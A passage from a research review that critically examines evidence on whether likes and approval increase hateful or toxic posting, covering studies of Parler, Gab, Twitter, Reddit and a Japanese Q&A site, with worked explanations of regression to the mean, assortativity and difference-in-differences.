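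Their analysis separates within-person from between-person comparisons. The within-person comparison tests whether approval changes behaviour, by checking whether someone posts more hate after getting more upvotes than they usually get. The between-person comparison shows only whether people who get many upvotes post more hate than people who get few.

The table gives the results from the first version of the study, which Markowitz and Taylor released in 2025. The last column gives the average number of observations per person. An observation is a hateful post in the first row and a week, month or longer period in the others.

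| Later hate measured in | Within-person link with upvotes | Between-person link with upvotes | Observations per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next hateful post | None | Negative | 7.6 |
| Next week | None | Positive | 5.4 |
| Next month | None | Positive | 2.4 |
| Next three months | None | Positive | 1.5 |
| Next six months | None | None | 1.2 |

The between-person results go in the opposite direction, but this may simply reflect how often people post hate. Someone who posts 50 hateful messages a week will usually collect more upvotes in total than someone who posts one, and will probably post more hate the following week too. If the weekly figures are totals, this would produce a positive link even if upvotes influenced no one. The negative link from post to post was tiny. For a message in which 9.6% of the words were hateful, one standard deviation more upvotes corresponded to about 9.5%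 hateful words in the next message.

The absence of any within-person link is more damaging to the theory, though less so over the longer periods. Comparing a person's behaviour at different times requires several observations of that person, but the six-month analysis had 150,742 observations from 124,241 people, so most people contributed only one. The weekly analysis is much more informative.

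The way the model handled upvotes may also have hidden an effect. Hateful posts got a median of one upvote, but a few got thousands, so the standard deviation was 139. Someone used to one upvote would be pleasantly surprised by ten, but in the model that rise is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, the same as going from 1,000 upvotes to 1,009. The learning formula described earlier has the same weakness because it also uses raw likes, while people may well respond to proportional changes.

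The post-to-post analysis also included only hateful posts, so it tested whether a user's next hateful post contained a higher percentage of hateful words, not whether the user posted hate again sooner or more often. A user who went from a one-word slur to a long racist essay would have scored as less hateful, because hateful words would make up a smaller share of the essay.

Markowitz and Taylor also tested whether approval makes hate more extreme, using a score that combined hateful words with negative ones. They again found no within-person link between approval and extremity over any period.

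### How the Parler study changed

The current version of Markowitz and Taylor's study, dated August 2026, separates posts from comments, which the first version had grouped together as "posts". Only comments could receive downvotes, so only comments can show how people respond to disapproval. Downvotes were also rare on Parler, averaging about one for every eleven comments.

In the current version, the odds ratio for hate in the next post is 0.96. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two situations, and 1 means no difference. Each one-unit increase in the study's measure of upvotes was associated with those odds being 4% lower. For a user with a 10% chance of posting hate next, the chance would fall to about 9.6%, or four fewer hateful posts in a thousand. This is the opposite of the theory's prediction, but the difference is too small to matter much. With millions of messages,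 even a trivial association can be statistically significant.

Markowitz and Taylor have also changed their conclusion. In 2025, they wrote that people on Parler did not appear to post more hate in response to approval, and that removing upvote counts might therefore do little to reduce it. They now describe the pattern over time as consistent with approval that builds up gradually, which is closer to Walther's theory, although they did not model how the build-up happens. Since they drew both conclusions from the same messages, the Parler results are best treated as unsettled.

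### Why the results might differ from Twitter's

One possible explanation is that users write their next post before most of the approval arrives. But *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014), a study of news comments, found that in 70 to 80% of cases, the share of upvotes on a comment was within one percentage point of its final value by the time the user commented again. Late approval also cannot explain why Gab users became more toxic in their next post after dislikes, unless dislikes arrive faster than likes. Nor does it explain the weekly results on Parler. Platforms could settle this by using their notification logs to compare what users wrote just before and just after they saw the likes.

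Markowitz and Taylor suggest that upvotes may matter less where hate is already normal. Someone posting on Parler could assume that most readers approved, and so would learn little from an upvote. This fits the group norms account well, since people cannot learn from a like that hate is acceptable if they already know it. It fits reward learning less well, because people can enjoy unexpected praise even from an audience they know to be friendly. Researchers could test the idea by following people who post in both like-minded and mixed groups on one platform. If the idea is right, likes should have more effect in the mixed groups.

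Gab and Parler users may also differ from those on other platforms. Israeli and Tsur (2022), in *Free speech or Free Hate Speech?*, note that people mainly attribute the growth of Gab and Parler to stricter moderation on Twitter, Facebook and Reddit. Many users may have arrived with fixed habits, perhaps after years of likes elsewhere, so approval could have made them hostile long before the studies began. Lasting differences between authors accounted for about a third of the variation in hate among hateful Parler posts, which gives this explanation some support, but the other two thirds was variation from post to post.

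Kolluri, Murthy and Vinton (2025), in *Quantifying the spread of racist content on fringe social media*, report that commenting on a racist post on Parler made people more likely to post new racist content. This finding is about joining a discussion rather than receiving approval, but it is evidence against the idea that everyone's behaviour was already fixed. Following the same people on Twitter and Parler over the same months would be a good test of self-selection.

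Finally, the studies measured different things. Jiang and colleagues compared the toxicity of 50 tweets before and after an unusual response, while Markowitz and Taylor counted words from a list. The changes on Twitter were so small that a study of 1,000 Gab posts would probably have missed them. Their small size could explain why a study found no link, but not why toxicity fell after likes. Using the same classifier and the same definition of unusual approval for all three collections would show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods.

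### Regression to the mean

The declines in toxicity on Gab may have little to do with likes. Yang and colleagues began with hateful posts, and a user's most hateful posts are usually followed by milder ones. This is called regression to the mean, and it happens whenever researchers select people at an extreme moment and measure them again.

A simple formula gives the expected score of the next post:

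expected next score = m + r(x − m)

Here m is the average toxicity of everyone's posts, x is the toxicity of the selected post, and r is the correlation between one post and the next. The formula assumes that scores vary equally on both occasions. Suppose the average is 0.2, the selected post scores 0.9 and the correlation is 0.4. The next post should score about 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.48, a large fall that would happen even if nobody had read the first post.

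Regression to the mean would therefore lower toxicity after likes, affirming replies and silence, which is the pattern Yang and colleagues found. It would also lower toxicity after dislikes, so it cannot easily explain the rise they found there. This makes the result for dislikes more interesting, despite the small number of cases.

To remove the problem, researchers need to compare equally hateful posts that received different reactions. Both authors' scores should then fall by about the same amount, and any remaining difference needs another explanation. Cheng and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for comment quality on four sites, including CNN and Breitbart. They trained a model to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its text alone. They then paired authors who had similar histories and whose comments had almost identical predicted quality, but readers had approved of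 one comment and disliked the other. CNN alone provided 35,640 pairs.

Commenters who received bad ratings wrote worse comments afterwards, while good ratings had no consistent effect. This resembles the Gab result for dislikes and offers little support for the idea that praise changes what people write. But the model's predictions correlated at only 0.22 with the actual votes, so two comments that it scored alike could differ in ways that were obvious to readers. For example, a sly insult in one of them could explain both the downvotes and the commenter's later behaviour. The study also measured general quality, not hostility.

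Matching does not always remove regression to the mean. In *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?*, Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2025) compared Reddit users whose post scored in the top quarter for its community with similar users whose post scored in the bottom half. They estimated that the successful users' posts over the next two weeks scored 57% higher than they would have without that success. The successful users also posted 2% more per day, and moderators removed about 2.6% fewer of their posts.

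Lambert and colleagues included only people who had not had a high-scoring post in the previous two weeks. Some of them must have been popular authors in a quiet spell, who were more likely to write the next hit and whose scores would have recovered anyway. Matching on scores from those two weeks cannot fully remove these authors, because they may have had the same scores as authors who were usually unpopular. Some of the 57% could therefore be recovery. A baseline of several months would help to tell the two groups apart.

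The other Reddit results are less open to this objection, and they complicate the theory. If people learned to repeat whatever earned upvotes, their later posts should have been more similar to the successful one, but they were very slightly less similar. The drop in removals also suggests that approval can encourage people to follow a community's rules, which may mean being civil on Reddit but uncivil on Gab.

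A related problem is that users who leave a platform have no later posts to measure. Cheng and colleagues found that commenters whose posts got no votes were the most likely to leave. If the most toxic Gab users left when nobody responded, average toxicity would fall even if no one who stayed became less toxic. Researchers can check for this by comparing how many users left after each kind of response and how toxic those users had been.

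### News and reach

The same news event can anger both the people who write hateful posts and the readers who like them, which makes approval seem to affect hateful posting more than it does. The Parler data cover the 2020 presidential election, so they probably include many such events, which should have pushed the within-person results upwards. Because the links were still close to zero, it is harder to argue that news created a false positive, although it may have hidden a small negative effect.

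Lambert and colleagues reduced the influence of news by matching users on when they posted, among other things. They acknowledge that events could still change how a community reacts in ways their data do not capture, and they recommend true experiments. If researchers assign approval at random, an event will affect users who receive many likes and users who receive few in the same way.

Ranking is harder to separate from approval, because likes can bring a post more readers and replies, which may also change what its author writes next. Lambert and colleagues describe an experiment in which Carman and colleagues artificially increased the upvotes on Reddit posts, which then ended up with more upvotes and replies. Even if researchers had followed the users who wrote those posts, they could not have told whether the extra votes or the extra replies had affected those users.

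Gab and Parler data cannot show what people would have done without feedback from others, but a laboratory experiment can include a group that sees none. *Beyond Likes* (2025) compared such a group with people who saw ratings from peers, from experts or from both. Participants who saw only peer ratings chose comments that peers rated higher (6.0 on average, against 5.0 without feedback) but experts rated lower (4.9 against 5.6). The experiment did not measure hostility, though, and choosing a comment in a study is very different from posting hate to friends.

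On a real platform, researchers could separate the effects of approval and reach by randomising both how many people see a hateful post and how many of its likes the author sees. If authors who saw more likes became more hostile at the same level of reach, approval would be the cause. If hostility rose only when more people saw the post, the cause would more likely be the replies or the larger audience. Researchers could vary the likes by hiding some of the real ones from the author, without adding any to hateful posts.

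## Toxic behaviour among connected users

Likes mainly affect the authors who receive them. A few well-rewarded authors could make a whole platform more hostile only if other users copied them, which is the fifth claim in the proposed loop. Most studies of copying first test whether toxic users are connected to other toxic users. They tend to be, but the tendency is usually modest, and copying is only one possible reason for it.

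### Measuring similarity between contacts

The usual measure of similarity in toxicity between connected users is the assortativity coefficient, the correlation between the toxicity scores at the two ends of each link. It is positive if users tend to have contacts like themselves and negative if their contacts tend to be unlike them. At 0, a user's score does not help predict their contacts' scores.

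Five invented users form a chain, each linked to the next: Ana (average toxicity 0.1), Ben (0.1), Cleo (0.2), Dev (0.4) and Eve (0.5). The calculation has three steps.

1. Average the scores, counting each person once for every link they have. Ana and Eve have one link each and the others have two, so the average is 2.0 / 8 = 0.25.
2. For each link, multiply the two users' distances from 0.25, then add up the results.
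3. Divide by half the sum of the squared distances, again counting each person once per link. Here that is 0.09.

| Link | Distances from 0.25 | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Ana–Ben | −0.15 and −0.15 | 0.0225 |
| Ben–Cleo | −0.15 and −0.05 | 0.0075 |
| Cleo–Dev | −0.05 and 0.15 | −0.0075 |
| Dev–Eve | 0.15 and 0.25 | 0.0375 |

The products add up to 0.06, so the coefficient is 0.06 / 0.09 = 0.67. If the same people formed a chain in the order Ana, Dev, Cleo, Ben, Eve, the coefficient would be −0.67, even though nobody's behaviour had changed.

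Some studies instead correlate each user's score with the average score of that user's contacts. This correlation is 0.97 in the original chain. An average varies less than a single contact's score, so this measure is often higher than assortativity on the same network, and the two are not directly comparable.

### Why contacts resemble each other

Suppose two connected users, Dev and Eve, are both fairly toxic. They may have been hostile before they met and liked that about each other, which is homophily in the strict sense. Dev may instead have been mild until he read Eve's posts and began to find insults funny, which is contagion. Or they may support the same football club and have both been furious about one refereeing decision, which would have made them more toxic even if they had never met.

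The difference matters to a platform, because removing Eve would make Dev milder only if he had been copying her.

Timing gives some clues. If people choose similar contacts, they are alike before they connect, whereas copying makes them more alike afterwards. Shared circumstances should also affect unconnected people. But even data that follow users over time can mislead. Jiang cites a paper by Shalizi and Thomas on the main difficulty, which is that people may choose contacts for a trait nobody has measured. If two people become friends because both have begun to resent immigrants, both may grow more hostile over the next year. If one starts posting abuse a month before the other, the second will appear to have copied the first.

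### Retweets and mentions among abusive users

In the Twitter study of people who had posted anti-immigrant or otherwise abusive tweets, Jiang also linked users who had retweeted or mentioned one another and compared the average toxicity of their original tweets. The last column below shows the correlation between each user's toxicity and that of their contacts, with more weight given to those they interacted with often.

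| Network | Users | Links | Assortativity | Correlation with contacts' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retweets, main sample | 2,985 | 9,016 | 0.195 | 0.445 |
| Mentions, main sample | 2,985 | 14,182 | 0.185 | 0.421 |
| Retweets, more bots included | 6,665 | 74,943 | 0.071 | 0.310 |
| Mentions, more bots included | 6,665 | 104,802 | 0.057 | 0.244 |

In the main retweet network, one contact's toxicity accounts for about 4% of the variation in a user's own toxicity (0.195²), and the average toxicity of a user's contacts accounts for about 20% (0.445²). Contacts' toxicity helps to predict a user's own, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

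To test whether the pattern could be due to chance, Jiang replaced the user at one end of every link with a random user. All the correlations then fell below 0.02 in absolute value, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The test does not show what caused the similarity, because random links would remove it whether users had chosen similar people, copied each other or shared circumstances.

The figures are lower when the sample includes more accounts that look automated. Jiang suggests that real people form more links with others like themselves. Roughly 88% of the retweet links in the larger sample involve at least one account that the main sample leaves out, so the larger sample's lower figures mostly describe those accounts.

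Everyone in the sample had posted abuse at least once, and the networks omit their links to users outside it. Correlations tend to be weaker within such a narrow group, so toxicity might cluster more strongly across Twitter as a whole.

Toxicity clustered almost as much in the mention network as in the retweet network. Because a mention can be an attack, this could mean that toxic users retweet toxic friends and also trade insults with toxic enemies. Walther's theory concerns friends, so the retweet result is better evidence for it.

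Jiang also scored only original tweets, which avoids a problem in *The influence of coordinated behavior on toxicity* (2023). That paper linked Twitter accounts that retweeted similar material and found that linked accounts had similar toxicity in a Conservative cluster and, to a lesser extent, in one other. But it scored each user on the most toxic tenth of their tweets, including retweets, so two accounts that had shared the same abusive tweets could get similar scores even if their own writing had nothing in common.

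### Who follows whom

*The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (Saveski, Roy and Roy, 2021) covers a much larger group that was not selected for abuse, made up of 4.4 million people who took part in 1.18 million conversations involving five US news outlets or candidates in the 2018 midterm elections. The researchers tested whether people who had posted at least one toxic tweet in these conversations tended to follow one another, and likewise people who had posted none. Assortativity, the measure of this tendency, was 0.15 in the news conversations and 0.125 in the election ones. If chance alone would make half of all follow links join users of the same kind, a coefficient of 0.15 means that 57.5% do.

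These values are modest, though higher than those for the networks of AI agents in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026).

Saveski and colleagues then excluded users with one to three toxic tweets, in case the classifier had mislabelled some of those tweets. Assortativity rose to 0.228 and 0.2. The increase may be due to cleaner labels or to differences in activity. The remaining toxic users had each posted at least four tweets, while about 45% of users in the news conversations had posted only one. If active users tend to follow other active users, the coefficient would rise even if tone had no effect on whom they followed.

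When Saveski and colleagues used the number of toxic tweets instead of the two categories, assortativity fell almost to zero (0.006 and 0.034). It was even closer to zero among users who had posted at least one toxic tweet. They found no evidence that highly toxic users are more likely to follow one another.

That seems to conflict with Jiang's results, which also came entirely from people who had posted abuse. But someone with 20 toxic tweets out of 2,000 has the same count as someone with 20 out of 25, while Jiang's average would be different for each. A few extremely prolific accounts can also dominate a correlation between counts. Following someone is a weaker tie than retweeting them, and many people follow accounts they rarely read. Recalculating the coefficient with each user's percentage of toxic tweets would show how much these differences matter.

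Much of the hostility in these conversations was between strangers. Toxic replies were more likely than other replies to come from people who had no connection to the author and few contacts in common. Toxic conversations also had fewer follow links among participants. A toxic tweet was more likely than a non-toxic one to receive a toxic reply, but that reply could have been retaliation as easily as imitation.

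A user's place in a conversation still helps predict whether their next reply will be toxic. Saveski and colleagues built a model that makes this prediction from the conversation so far and the user's relationships with the people in it. Given one toxic and one non-toxic reply, the model would rate the toxic one as more likely to be toxic about 75% of the time in the news conversations and 80% in the election ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

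### Contact with political opponents

Hanley and Durumeric tested ten possible predictors of a user's toxicity, including the number of followers, the age of the account and the user's politics. They collected 89.6 million English tweets posted in 2022 by 43,151 people in the United States. All of these people followed politicians or other political accounts, so they were probably more interested in politics than most Twitter users.

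The best predictor of a user's toxicity was the average toxicity of the accounts they mentioned. When that average was 0.1 higher, the user's own toxicity was about 0.08 higher. The correlation was 0.318, so this predictor alone accounts for about 10% of the variation in toxicity between users. The full model explained about 21% among users whose data were not used to fit it. In the network of individual users linked by mentions, assortativity was only 0.071.

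The range of political views among the accounts a user mentioned had almost the same correlation with toxicity, at 0.317. The user's own position between left and right was barely correlated with it (0.054). People with politically mixed contacts therefore tended to be more toxic than people who kept to their own side, which counts against the idea that hostility mainly grows in groups of like-minded users.

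However, a mention shows whom a user addressed, not what that user had read. Someone who insults politicians from the other party will have politically mixed "contacts" because the hostility led to the contact. Hanley and Durumeric also averaged toxicity over the same year for users and the accounts they mentioned, so the averages do not show who became toxic first.

*Dynamics of toxic behavior in the Covid-19 vaccination debate* (2023) reports that before May 2021, the most toxic quarter of vaccine supporters on Twitter interacted with opponents of vaccination at 6.5 times the rate of other supporters, while the most toxic quarter of opponents interacted with supporters at 2.8 times the rate of other opponents. After May, the rate for the most toxic supporters rose to about 13 times that of other supporters, and from June supporters as a whole became more toxic.

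The study suggests that some of the supporters' toxicity may have spread from opponents, but that contagion is unlikely to explain the whole trend. The order of events fits contagion and also fits a simpler account, in which supporters lost patience with people who refused the vaccine and sought them out.

### The tone of a community or conversation

People may match the tone of a community without copying any particular contact. *Non-Polar Opposites* (2022) compared how toxic Reddit users were in their home community and elsewhere. Regular members of the alt-right community and two other highly toxic ones wrote less toxic comments in other communities. Regular members of the left-wing and socialist communities, where toxicity was low, were more toxic elsewhere.

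Other research on Reddit suggests the same. *From Toxicity to Conformity* (2025), a study of Telegram, cites work by Rajadesingan and colleagues in which users of political communities quickly adapted to local norms. According to the summary in *How Growing Toxicity Manifests*, newcomers partly learned these norms before they began participating. If so, people can pick up a community's tone just by reading, before they have any contacts there or have received any likes.

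If users adapt their behaviour to each community, this would limit how far hostility spreads, because someone who learns to post insults in one community may not post them in another. But communities also discuss different subjects, and some subjects may make people ruder wherever they are discussed.

*How Growing Toxicity Manifests* shows that subject and tone can change together. Over six months in 2023, users whose posts about immigration grew more toxic moved towards alarmist topics, while those whose toxicity fell moved towards law and policy. The study did not measure what these users had read, so it is not evidence of contagion. It does suggest that two contacts could also become more toxic together by taking up the same alarmist topic.

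Norms can also form within a single conversation. *The Power of Social Norms* (2022) found that when a toxic reply on Twitter was followed by another toxic response, fewer people posted non-toxic replies. People who saw two toxic replies in a row may have decided that toxicity was acceptable, or the calmer ones may have left the conversation.

*Modelling the Spread of Toxicity and Exploring its Mitigation* (2025) sorts users into "amplifiers", who send more toxicity than they receive, "attenuators", who send less, and "copycats", who send about as much as they receive. It suggests that, because users differ in this way, infectious disease models may describe the spread of toxicity poorly.

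That warning is sensible, but the comparison does not fully support the labels. In the five-user chain, Eve scores 0.5 and her only contact, Dev, scores 0.4, so she would count as an amplifier even if she had never reacted to anything Dev wrote. The most toxic people in any network will usually count as amplifiers, because almost all their contacts are less toxic.

### Hostility from allies and opponents in Israel

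Zoizner and Levy (2025), in *How social media users adopt the toxic behaviors*, tried to measure copying more directly. They analysed about a million tweets by 12,481 Israeli Twitter users in 2023 and about six million by the 713,231 accounts those users followed. They tracked the same users over time and tested the results on a second dataset.

Their study separates toxicity from a user's political allies (the in-group) and toxicity from opponents (the out-group). It also separates impolite style from intolerant substance. In *A Closer Look at Multidimensional Online Political Incivility*, Pendzel, Lotan and colleagues had already used this distinction to label 13,000 American political tweets. For example, "This budget is a load of crap" is impolite but attacks no group. "Supporters of that party should lose the right to vote" is intolerant, even though it has no rude words.

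Toxicity from allies was the main predictor of users' own toxicity. The associations with toxicity from opponents were smaller and less consistent. When allies were impolite, users were more impolite and more intolerant of political groups.

The difference between allies and opponents fits the group norms account, in which people learn from fellow members what is acceptable to say. If retaliation were the only cause, we would expect the opposite difference, since people have more reason to retaliate against opponents. Ordinary reward learning gives no reason to expect a difference in either direction, because reading a friend's insult brings the reader no likes. But if allies' insults received many visible likes, readers might conclude that their own insults could too.

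The link between impoliteness and later intolerance is the more worrying result, because platforms generally tolerate rudeness. Perhaps coarse language from allies makes harsher views seem acceptable. Or the classifier may have confused the two, since people often express intolerance rudely. Pendzel and colleagues report that even advanced classifiers had difficulty with this kind of labelling.

The measure of exposure is also rough. The data contain only about eight tweets per followed account, and they show what those accounts posted, not what appeared in anyone's feed. Because people tend to follow their own side, they may see opponents mostly through recommended tweets, quotes and replies. The study could therefore have missed more of the hostility from opponents than from allies, which would make opponents seem less influential than they were.

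Shared circumstances are a bigger problem, because 2023 was an exceptionally tense year in Israeli politics. In January, the government announced a plan to overhaul the courts. *How Democratic Backsliding Shapes Citizens’ Political Behavior on Social Media* (Zoizner and Levy) compares the same users' tweets before and after the announcement. Users posted about politics less often afterwards, but their political posts contained more offensive and intolerant language. Their networks also became more politically diverse.

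An event like this could produce the main result even if users didn't copy one another. Opponents of the plan would have had the same reason to be angry at the same time, so a user's toxicity would have risen with their allies'. It might have followed the other side's toxicity less closely, because supporters of the plan were angry about different things on different days. Comparing users who shared the same politics and followed the same news, but whose contacts differed in tone, would make this explanation easier to rule out.

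The Israeli results do not necessarily conflict with Hanley and Durumeric's finding that toxic users have politically mixed contacts. Following shows whom people choose to read and mentioning shows whom they choose to address, so the results would both be true if people learned hostility from allies and directed it at opponents. To test this, researchers would need to record both what users read and whom they then insulted.

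Even those records could not fully separate users copying each other's toxicity from users choosing similar contacts or sharing the same anger. Randomly varying what users see can separate these explanations. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2023) did this with a browser extension that hid toxic posts from some users, partly to test whether toxicity is contagious.

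## Experiments on approval: like buttons, payments and artificial feedback

A few studies look at cases in which someone changed the approval itself, such as a website adding a like button or an experimenter giving out likes. This reduces the influence of news and other outside events. Most of these studies measure something other than toxicity.

### A website adds a like button

Goto and Tsuru (2025), in *Social Approval Seeking and Misperceived Legitimization*, used two changes at a large Japanese question-and-answer site. At noon on 26 June 2018, without warning, the site began giving every user 39 tokens a week to award to questions and answers they valued. Each post displayed the number of tokens it had received, so tokens worked much like likes. Before then, users could not see how others rated a post. From 20 September, users could exchange tokens for coupons from private companies,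 with each token worth about 7 yen (roughly 6 US cents). 62% of posts received no tokens.

Everyone got the tokens at the same moment, which left no group without them for comparison. Goto and Tsuru therefore compared people who probably cared a lot about approval with people who probably cared less. They treated users as approval-seeking if they had a public profile on another social media site, such as Twitter. About 59% of the 22,000 or so people who answered questions around the time of each change had one. The method is called difference-in-differences:

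effect = (change among users with public profiles) − (change among users without them)

Suppose average toxicity rises from 0.05 to 0.30 among users with profiles and from 0.02 to 0.05 among the rest. The changes are 0.25 and 0.03, so the estimated effect is 0.22. The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a scandal in the news. It works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. This assumption is more believable because their toxicity had followed similar trends in the two weeks before each change.

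The site closes each question to new answers after 15 days. Goto and Tsuru used only questions already open when the change came and compared the answers posted before and after it, so the results can't be due to more provocative questions being asked after the change. They measured toxicity with a program that calculated how closely the words in each answer resembled those in answers that moderators had deleted.

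Toxicity rose more among users with public profiles than among the others, by 0.22 standard deviations after the tokens arrived and by 0.49 after the coupons. If the scores follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.22 moves a typical answer from the 50th percentile to the 59th, and a rise of 0.49 moves it to the 69th. Moderators also deleted more of these users' answers. The increase was about one percentage point after the tokens, when the usual rate was 3.2%, and 1.5 points after the coupons, although the second figure could be due to chance. Moderators might notice one extra deletion per hundred answers, unlike the minute changes that Jiang and colleagues found on Twitter.

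### Do public profiles measure a need for approval?

The study relies on a rough proxy for approval seeking. Users counted as having a public profile if they linked to one or if their username also appeared on another social media site. About 17% of users had links and 42% had matching usernames. These figures add up to 59%, the share of users classed as approval seekers, so roughly seven in ten of that group apparently qualified by username alone. Some of the matching accounts may belong to strangers. Other usernames may match only because the site lets people register through a social media account for convenience.

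Random mistakes of this kind would make the difference between the groups look smaller, so they are unlikely to have created the effect. But the groups may differ in something other than their need for approval. For example, people who use several social networks might be quicker to notice a new feature and try it.

Goto and Tsuru tried to rule this out by looking at users whose public profiles had been inactive for a year, and who were presumably not seeking approval there. They found no significant change in these users' toxicity relative to other users. But the test, as they describe it, compares inactive users with everyone else, including the active users whose toxicity was supposedly rising. If the inactive users had stayed the same after the coupons arrived, their toxicity should have fallen relative to everyone else's by at least 0.29 standard deviations (59% of 0.49). The estimated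 difference was almost exactly zero. Taken at face value, this means the inactive users became more toxic too, which counts against the proxy.

Turnover is another concern. About 78% of users answered only once in the 30 days around each change, so the people who answered after a change were mostly different from those who answered before it. Hostile users with public profiles may have started answering more often, even if no individual became more hostile. The mix of ages, sexes and experience stayed stable, as did the share of each group that logged in, but these figures do not measure users' past hostility.

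Results for different kinds of user give some reason to take this seriously. Goto and Tsuru separated users whose posts moderators had previously removed from those with a clean record, then divided the clean group by whether their language resembled that of known rule-breakers. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more toxicity rose among users with public profiles.

| Users | After tokens | After coupons |
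|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Clean record, language like rule-breakers' | 0.11 | 1.28 |
| Clean record, other language | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Posts previously removed | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The overall figure should be close to the average of the three groups, weighted by number of answers. This is true after the coupons, when the weighted average is 0.57. After the tokens, the weighted average is only about 0.06, much less than the overall figure of 0.22. A shift towards more hostile users could produce this gap, but splitting the data also leaves fewer answers to compare under each question, which can change the estimates. Comparing only people who answered both before and after each change would help identify the cause.

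The effect of the tokens may also have been temporary. According to Goto and Tsuru, the two groups had similar toxicity just before the coupons arrived. If the tokens had made approval seekers more hostile in the long term, a gap should have remained in September.

### Misperceived legitimisation

Oddly, becoming more toxic did not seem to earn users more tokens overall. As users with public profiles became more toxic, they received more tokens from other toxic users but fewer from non-toxic users and from the people whose questions they answered. Goto and Tsuru report a small net loss, but it is uncertain because the published estimates do not add up. After tokens were introduced, the gain from toxic users was 0.078 per post and the losses were 0.022 and 0.024, yet the reported total fell by 0.017.

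If there was a net loss, simple reward learning cannot explain the results, because it should have taught users to be milder, especially once tokens were worth money. Goto and Tsuru attribute the results to misperceived legitimisation, in which people who have kept hostile opinions to themselves see a toxic post with likes, overestimate how many readers approve, and decide it is safe to be hostile.

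They tested this with records of what was on the site's front page when each user logged in. The page listed the newest posts and changed quickly, so what a user saw depended partly on luck.

| On the front page at login | Rise after tokens | Rise after coupons |
|---|---|---|
| No toxic post | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Toxic post without likes | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Toxic post with likes | 0.23 | 0.73 |

Toxicity rose only among people who had seen a toxic post with likes. If they had simply been copying hostility, toxic posts without likes should have had some effect too. Because the likes were on other people's posts, the result fits the group norms account better than Walther's theory.

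However, who saw a liked toxic post may not have been entirely random. Judging by the sample sizes, about three quarters of the answers written after the tokens arrived came from people who had seen one. Such posts were therefore visible most of the time, and the people who missed them may have logged in at unusual hours. If hostile users tend to be online when other hostile users are posting and giving likes, some of the difference between the two groups would come from who was online at the time.

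*Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports a related misjudgement. People, particularly those who spent a lot of time learning about politics on social media, overestimated how outraged a post's writer was. In experiments, this led them to overestimate how outraged the group was and how far its norms favoured hostility. On the Japanese site, the supposed mistake was about readers' approval instead of writers' anger, but either mistake would make hostility look more normal than it is.

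Misperception could also explain why the effect of the tokens seems to have faded. Users who expected toxic answers to be popular would eventually notice that most readers were not rewarding such answers. But toxic users might not notice if they were surrounded by people like themselves. After the tokens arrived, pairs of users who became "friends" on the site did have more similar levels of toxicity, which resembles homophily on Twitter.

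### Likes for outrage on Twitter

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues used real tweets and experiments to study moral outrage, meaning anger or disgust at a perceived wrong. People can express moral outrage without being toxic.

The researchers trained a classifier to detect outrage, using 26,000 tweets about five controversies. It agreed with human labels 75% of the time. They then collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court. The other half, who were less politically engaged on average, had tweeted about a passenger being forcibly removed from a United Airlines plane.

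The analysis tested whether people posted more outrage the day after their outraged tweets received more likes and shares. It controlled for how much they tweeted, how much outrage they had posted in the past week, and how much feedback their other tweets received. This addresses a weakness of Jiang and colleagues' study, which did not separate approval of hostile tweets from approval of harmless ones.

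When feedback on users' tweets expressing outrage doubled, the outrage they expressed the next day rose by 2 to 3%. For someone who posts two such tweets a day, that is about one extra tweet every three weeks, and only if the feedback stays doubled. Brady and colleagues call the effect small but argue that it could add up over time, particularly for politicians and others with large followings. The effect was weaker among people with a longer history of tweeting, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked.

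Outrage increased in both groups after unexpectedly high feedback, while unexpectedly low feedback had no consistent effect. Jiang and colleagues found nearly the reverse for toxicity, which changed mostly after tweets that received less feedback than expected. Brady and colleagues suggest that people notice extra likes more easily than missing ones. That is plausible, but it makes the Twitter result on toxicity harder to explain.

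People also posted more outrage if the accounts they followed and their own followers were politically extreme, whatever their own politics. Feedback had less influence in these networks. Brady and colleagues think that users there can already see from their feeds that outrage is normal, much as Markowitz and Taylor suggest about hate on Parler. Brady and colleagues estimated how extreme each network was from whom its members followed, but they did not measure how much outrage it contained, because there were more than 27 million accounts, too many to analyse.

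The findings held when the researchers controlled for events that affected everyone on a given day, but news that angered only some users could still explain part of the result.

### Artificial likes in an experiment

Brady and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling the likes in two experiments with 120 people each. All the participants were politically liberal, to match the tweets. The first experiment had two stages.

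1. **Learn the norm.** Participants scrolled through 12 real tweets that supposedly came from their new network. For half of the participants, nine of the tweets expressed outrage. For the other half, none did.
2. **Choose what to share.** In each of 30 rounds, participants saw an outraged tweet and a neutral one on the same political topic, and chose one to retweet. They then saw how many likes it received. An outraged tweet usually got about 250 and a neutral one usually about 25, with occasional exceptions to make the pattern less obvious.

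In the first round, before receiving any likes, people who had seen mostly outrage favoured the outraged tweet by odds of about five to one, while those who had seen only neutral tweets favoured the neutral one by less than two to one. The likes then raised the odds of choosing outrage in both groups. The odds rose by about 4% per round among people who had seen outrage and by about 10% among those who had seen neutral tweets, which would multiply the second group's odds roughly sixteenfold over the whole session.

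In the second experiment, participants saw either a neutral or an outraged network, then earned more likes for tweets that matched it. The odds of choosing the rewarded kind of tweet rose by 6% per round in the neutral network and by 3% in the outraged one, so likes can encourage restraint as well as outrage. Brady and colleagues interpret the slower learning in the outraged network as a sign that its norms had made likes less important. Alternatively, most participants there may already have been choosing outrage in the first round, leaving them less to learn.

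Because the researchers controlled the likes, the experiments are strong evidence that approval can change what people share, but much weaker evidence that it does so in ordinary life. The researchers told participants to work out what the network liked and offered them a chance to earn a bonus for collecting likes, so outrage was the sensible choice. Participants also picked from ready-made tweets, and someone who clicks on an angry tweet about climate policy for money might never write one. A tenfold difference in likes is also far larger than the 17% that Motte found for toxic tweets by members of Congress, so learning on a real platform should be slower and noisier.

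### Likes that change opinions

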